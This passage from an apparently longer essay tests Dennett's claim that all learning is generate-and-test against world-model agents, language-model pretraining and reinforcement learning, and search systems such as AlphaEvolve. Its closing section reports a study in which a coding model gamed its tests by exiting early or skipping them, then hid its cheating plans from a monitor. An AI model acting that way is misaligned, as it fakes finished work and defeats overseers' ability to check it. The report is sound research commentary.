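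The bonus looks a lot like the behaviourists' curiosity drive but has a different purpose. Sutton and Pinette's program could learn from whatever it came across without being rewarded for it. Dyna needed the bonus to make it go where there might be something new to learn.

Newer systems have a similar problem. When a program predicts many steps ahead, each prediction builds on the last, so small errors add up. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of a robot that chose its actions using a model called V-JEPA 2.1. The tasks took between 16 and 53 steps, but the model could reliably rank actions only five to ten steps ahead. The robot rarely finished a task when it looked at the scene once and then planned from predictions alone. Letting it see the real result of each step helped a little, and giving it nearby subgoals helped most.

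One way round this is to imagine only a short distance ahead. In *DexWAC* (2026), a system for controlling robot hands, every imagined sequence starts from a real observation and stops after a few steps. Another way is to keep updating the model, because a fixed model fails most often in situations that the program reaches only after its behaviour has changed. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system called World-VLA-Loop that feeds the program's new behaviour back into the model.

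### Is Dyna a Popperian creature?

In Dyna, the world model and the stored values together serve as Dennett's inner environment. They do more than he required, because a mechanism that blocked certain movements without predicting anything would have been enough if it mostly blocked the bad ones.

In some of his later discussions, Dennett counts an animal as Popperian, meaning that it tests options internally, if it uses information from its surroundings to filter what it does instead of acting blindly. Fish qualify by that standard. Godfrey-Smith objects that the standard is too low, because classical conditioning also changes what an animal does before any reward, and so would be enough. He thinks a Popperian creature must be able to work out what would happen if it did something, and choose on that basis. Otherwise it filters its actions without testing them internally, and the likeness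 to natural selection is lost. He thinks this requirement is demanding, and that it's unclear whether any animals besides humans meet it.

Dyna passes this stricter test, at least for sequences of actions. It predicts the result of a move, estimates how good that result is and changes its preferences to match. It can also join parts of different trips into a route it has never followed, but only from moves it has already made. Its model has no information about an action it has never tried in a given place, and Sutton's version with the bonus treated such an action as changing nothing.

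Godfrey-Smith describes a further ability, in which an animal sees the wind shake fruit from a tree and realises that it could shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle of this kind, and only the children solved it. A simple Dyna program would also fail. It could learn that fruit falls when the wind blows, but it would have to shake a branch, perhaps by accident, before it could simulate doing so.

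Dyna also differs from a person weighing up a decision because its imagined practice need not concern the choice it currently faces. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this kind of practice "background planning". It improves a program's habits in advance so that the program can act quickly later. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes something closer to deliberation, in which a single network proposes an action, generates a picture of the likely result, and uses the picture to decide whether to go ahead or consider something else. The network learned first from examples of such planning and then from rewards for completing tasks, which taught it when to imagine further options and which ones to consider. This is a working example of Dennett's last step, an inner environment that conditioning could improve during a creature's life.

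### The part that does not learn by reward

So far Dyna fits Dennett's account well, but it doesn't learn its world model by generate-and-test. When the program steps forward from B and arrives at C, it records that this move leads to C, rather than trying out several predictions and keeping the one that brings the most reward.

Sutton and Barto call learning "selectional" if the learner tries alternatives and compares their consequences, and "associative" if it links what it learns to particular situations. Natural selection is selectional but not usually associative. Learning from examples with the right answers supplied is associative but not selectional, because the learner can use the answers to correct itself without trying alternatives. The learning described by Thorndike's law of effect is both, and so is reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto describe the law as a simple combination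 of search and memory, and they cite Dennett's essay among works that treat it as a basic principle of behaviour.

By this standard, learning a world model is only associative, because the world supplies the right answer each time, namely the state that came next. Sutton and Pinette's learning rule even descended from a model of classical conditioning that Sutton and Barto published in 1981. So the form of learning that Godfrey-Smith raises against Dennett also built the internal model in work that cites Dennett.

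A defender of Dennett could rightly point out that selection can decide which evidence a learner collects, since Dyna's choices determine what its model learns. Dyna found the shortcut only because it tried something that its model gave it no other reason to try. But the learner must still turn the evidence into a prediction, and Dyna does that without selecting among rival predictions. It also does not need reward to do this, as the first 100 circuits of the 1985 experiment showed. Dyna is good evidence that selection can move inside a learner, as Dennett proposed, but it is also a counterexample to his claim that all learning works by selection.

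### Dreamer 4

The Dreamer series of programs applies the same division of labour on a much larger scale. Its best-known test is finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, where a player must gather materials and make a series of tools before mining one. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* describes an earlier version, which was the first program to do this without any human data. It learned from its own play, and Scientific American (2025) reported that it took about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. An expert human can do this in 20 to 30 minutes.

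Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model to predict how the game would respond to a player's actions, largely from existing videos and records of what players did. Then they trained the agent by reinforcement learning inside that model. In the real game, it became the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded data. It did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings, and it used a hundredth of the data.

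Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with agents that only learned to copy recorded actions. Copying is associative learning, since the recordings supply the answer at each step. Dreamer 4 succeeded more often and worked faster, which suggests that practising for reward inside the model added something that copying did not. That practice depended on a model that had learned by prediction from the games of other players, who had already done the exploring.

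## Language models: prediction, reward and search

Developers train language models in much the same order as Dreamer 4, which learned first by predicting recorded games and then by practising for reward. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a grader rewards the good ones. After training, it can also propose solutions in a search while a separate program checks them.

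Reinforcement learning and search fit Dennett's description of generate-and-test fairly easily, but pretraining does not. Nobody seems to have applied the 1975 essay by name to language models, although Sutton and five colleagues cited it in their 2024 work on neural networks in general.

### Learning from a reward and learning from a label

Suppose a model has to answer a question with A or B. It has a score for each answer, a and b, and turns the scores into probabilities:

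P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Both scores start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992, makes the model sample an answer and then changes the scores according to the reward. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, give the general form, which for a single choice is:

change = learning rate × reward × ∇ log P(sampled answer)

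The last term is the gradient, the direction that would make the sampled answer more likely. Here it is 0.5 for the sampled answer's score and −0.5 for the other score. If the learning rate is 1 and the model samples A and gets a reward of 1, a rises to 0.5 and b falls to −0.5, which raises the probability of A to about 0.73.

Now suppose the model gets the label "A" instead of a reward. Gradient descent computes which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes that change. With the usual measure of error, −log P(A), it raises a by 0.5 and lowers b by 0.5, the same result as with the reward, but without the model trying an answer.

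The two methods differ when the model samples the wrong answer. If it samples B and gets a reward of 0, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient by 0 and changes nothing. The label would still have raised the probability of A to 0.73. Many programs subtract an average reward first, so that a poor answer becomes less likely. With an average of 0.5, the failed B would lower b by 0.25 and raise a by 0.25. This works well with two possible answers, but with thousands, making one wrong answer less likely does little to help find the right one.

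If only answer A earns a reward, the average update under REINFORCE is the update from training on A as the label, multiplied by P(A), the probability that the model gives A. When P(A) is 0.5, the model learns half as fast as it would from the label. When P(A) is one in a million, the model would need about a million attempts to get its first reward. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already gives good answers some of the time, and pretraining provides one. Simon had made the same point about generate-and-test in general.

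Long answers are also harder to learn from, because one reward may have to cover many choices. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, quotes an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A program plays 100 games of Pong, makes 200 moves in each, and wins 12. The learning rule then encourages all 2,400 moves from the games it won and discourages the other 17,600, including any good ones. This works only because, over many games, good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses.

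Reinforcement learning of this kind is generate-and-test and is close to Thorndike's law of effect. But it selects only among answers. Once the grader has scored an answer, the gradient determines how to change each parameter, and the program does not try out rival changes.

### Two readings of pretraining

In pretraining, the label is the token that came next in the text. A defender of Dennett could say that this is still generate-and-test, because the model's prediction is a candidate and the error measure is the test. On this view, the text counts as the arbitrary input that Dennett's argument from information requires, since nobody arranged it to suit the network's current state.

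In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that learning from evaluative feedback underlies most of modern AI, including language models. At each step, training scores the current prediction and uses the result to improve it. Rothschild sees this as a partial vindication of the tradition of Thorndike and Skinner, who thought that a few simple learning processes could explain a wide range of abilities.

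On the other reading, pretraining involves correction without selection. A reward only measures how good an answer was, whereas a label also supplies the right answer, so the model in the example above could learn without making an attempt. Computing the gradient likewise gives a useful change to the parameters without comparing several candidates. Rothschild himself contrasts gradient descent with methods that search among whole hypotheses.

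The second reading seems better. If every correction counts as a test, then so does the strengthening of a link between a bell and food, and the word "test" again means very little. On Sutton and Barto's distinction, pretraining is associative but not selectional, like the way Dyna learns its world model. This is awkward for Dennett's second premise, that an AI program can learn only by generate-and-test, because a language model learns a great deal in pretraining without it.

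A mathematical result may seem to rescue the first reading. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simple form of evolution in a single neural network. A program makes a small random change to every parameter. It always accepts the change if the error does not rise, and otherwise accepts it with a probability of

e^(−βΔU)

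where ΔU is the increase in error and β sets how strict the test is. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the random changes become very small, the average result over many runs is the same as gradient descent.

Suppose that raising one parameter by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.01. The program adds or subtracts 0.01 at random, and β is 1. It accepts every decrease and about 99% of the increases. The increases don't quite cancel the decreases, so the parameter falls by 0.00005 per attempt on average. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00005 would lower it by the same amount at every step.

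So blind variation and selection could, in principle, achieve the same result as gradient descent. But gradient descent uses the gradient to avoid having to try changes that turn out to be harmful. In the example, each random change is 200 times as large as the average progress. The proof also covers only the simplest kind of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

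Sutton has a different objection to treating pretraining as a model of learning. In a September 2025 podcast interview, which Rothschild quotes, he said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Supervised learning means learning from labels, and Sutton argued that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Rothschild agrees that animals don't find labelled examples in nature, but suggests that their brains may make their own. On one theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and what it then senses serves as the label. If this is right, animals also do a lot of learning without selection. Dennett's claim was about every possible kind of learner, so pretraining counts against it even if Sutton is right about animals.

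A defender of Dennett can better reply that people wrote the text that language models learn from. Writers try out sentences and discard most of them, and readers preserve some books and forget others, so a model trained on the surviving text learns from the products of a vast amount of earlier generate-and-test. Dennett's remarks on deep learning in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) lend some support to this reply. He grouped deep learning with natural selection as a bottom-up process that can produce competence without comprehension, but he thought that such systems still depended on human understanding.

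This supports only the weaker claim that the ability to learn, or the material learned, ultimately comes from selection. A small experiment illustrates how selection can prepare networks to learn by gradient descent. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that networks shaped by simulated natural selection at first did about as well as ordinary ones, but further training could quickly bring them to the best performance.

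### Networks that stop learning

Gradient descent may still need help from random variation if training goes on long enough. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of the pictures right in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. Other experiments in the paper showed the problem inside such networks, where many units (the simple parts that play the role of neurons) had become inactive or too similar to one another.

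Dohare and colleagues, who include Sutton, developed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It estimates how useful each unit is from the size of its output and the strength of its outgoing connections, and periodically replaces the least useful unit with a new one that has random incoming connections. The new unit's outgoing connections start at 0 so it does not disturb what the network has learned. Gradient descent then develops the unit, which cannot be replaced for a fixed number of updates. In one layer of 512 units, about one unit was replaced every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn.

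This is a clear case of generate-and-test. Dohare and colleagues describe the process as variation and selection among units, and they cite Dennett's "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" and Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* as earlier examples of the idea.

They conclude that lasting learning requires a random component that gradient descent does not provide. One of their results suggests that this conclusion is too strong. A penalty on large connection strengths adds no randomness, yet networks with this penalty kept improving over at least 5,000 image tasks. The penalty worked less well for a simulated ant learning to walk. It made the connections so weak that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking, and adding random renewal gave better results.

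Language models have a related problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese. The smallest model learned Vietnamese more slowly right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh. All the models eventually declined. Larger models lasted longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

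Resetting all of a model's parameters is a poor solution because it also erases what the model knows. In tests of continued pretraining, *FIRE* (2026) found that a fully reset language model could not outperform one that had already lost some of its ability to learn. Random renewal is useful only if it is selective. But the networks in all these studies learned well for a long time before they needed any renewal, so the results support a role for selection in keeping a network able to learn, but do not weaken the case against Dennett's stronger claim.

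### Rewards that follow the answers

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested whether it matters that a model's rewards depend on what it does. Schulz borrowed the design from studies in which two dogs received the same electric shocks but only one could end them. Pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy had a 90% chance of a reward if it chose B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both also received a small penalty for starting with B.

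Over eight pairs, the copies with control over their rewards chose B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins did so in 634. Schulz then gave both copies in each pair a new game with different symbols and measured how much each improved from its own starting point. Averaged over training, the copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more than their twins, and they improved more in all eight pairs. Both groups ended up at about the same level, so the difference was in speed. With a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage was similar, at 3.90 points.

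Other copies had no reward training in the first game. They learned the new game about as fast as the twins without control, so rewards unrelated to a model's answers did little harm. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than these unrewarded copies, while copies that only imitated the answers of the copies with control, without the individual rewards, gained 3.35 points more. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from practising the right answers. Selection was needed to find those answers, but imitating them worked almost as well as the reward training.

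In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so that both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same ones. Each batch of eight games contained two with the answers B and then A. One copy always received a reward for each of those two games, while the other received a reward for each of two games picked at random. Both copies then learned a new three-step task from labels. The copies whose rewards had depended on the answers gained 8.67 points more than the others over the first eight updates, and they again gained more in every pair.

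This second experiment shows that consistent testing matters, even when the candidates come from elsewhere. It does not show that a learner has to generate candidates itself, because neither copy tried out its own answers. Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards were essential, or whether any training that pushed the network consistently in one direction would have worked. If it would, labels might work too. The models were small, only some of their parameters could change, and the tasks were simple games, so it is unclear how far the result extends to large models.

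### Search with a checker

Search is the closest match to the programs Dennett had in mind in 1975. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. A checker runs and scores each new version. The system stores promising versions and includes some of them in later prompts to the language models, so each round can build on earlier successes.

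In one result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers using 48 multiplications. The obvious method needs 64, and a shortcut that the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

Here the language model is the generator and the checker is the tester. The checker works like Dennett's inner environment, since a bad proposal fails in a test run before anyone relies on it. The system can find something new without changing the model's parameters, because the stored collection of programs improves during the search.

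The division of labour is also relevant to Dennett's disagreement with Valéry over whether genius lies mainly in choosing. Random changes to a program would usually break it, and a checker could spend a very long time rejecting them. A language model has learned from existing programs what sensible code looks like, so many more of its proposals are worth testing. Much of AlphaEvolve's success therefore depends on its generator, which is good largely because of pretraining.

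### Gaming the grader

A tester can also reward the wrong thing. Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning* that the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the system should achieve. The system learns from the reward it gets, which may not match what the researcher wanted.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that was being trained to write code and was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. A flaw in the setup let a program quit before all the tests had run and still count as having passed. The model learned to write programs that did this, and also learned to trigger an instruction that skipped the tests.

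This is the same problem as Dennett's badly matched reinforcers. Code that passes the tests normally works, just as food that tastes pleasant is normally nutritious. Training strengthened whatever led to the reward, and the flaw let the model earn the reward without writing working code. A second tester did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers also penalised the model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide those plans and often went on cheating.

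Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* offers one possible safeguard. It shares part of Dennett's thesis but approaches it through economics, starting from the question of why companies exist in a market. Branwen answers that a fast learning process can go wrong if it follows an imperfect measure of success, so a slower process should select on the real outcome. A company can set any internal targets, but it eventually goes bankrupt if they do not lead to profit.

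The essay gives the example of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play a video game in which teams try to capture each other's flags. The agents learned to earn points during play, but an agent could collect many points and still lose the match. A second process therefore replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often. It also changed how much reward each agent got for different events. In Dennett's terms, selection in the outer environment improved the inner one.

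The outer process is slow because it uses so little information. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would have only one result for judging millions of decisions. Developers of language models usually can't wait for that kind of selection, so when they find that a model scores well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure, they fix the test and train again.
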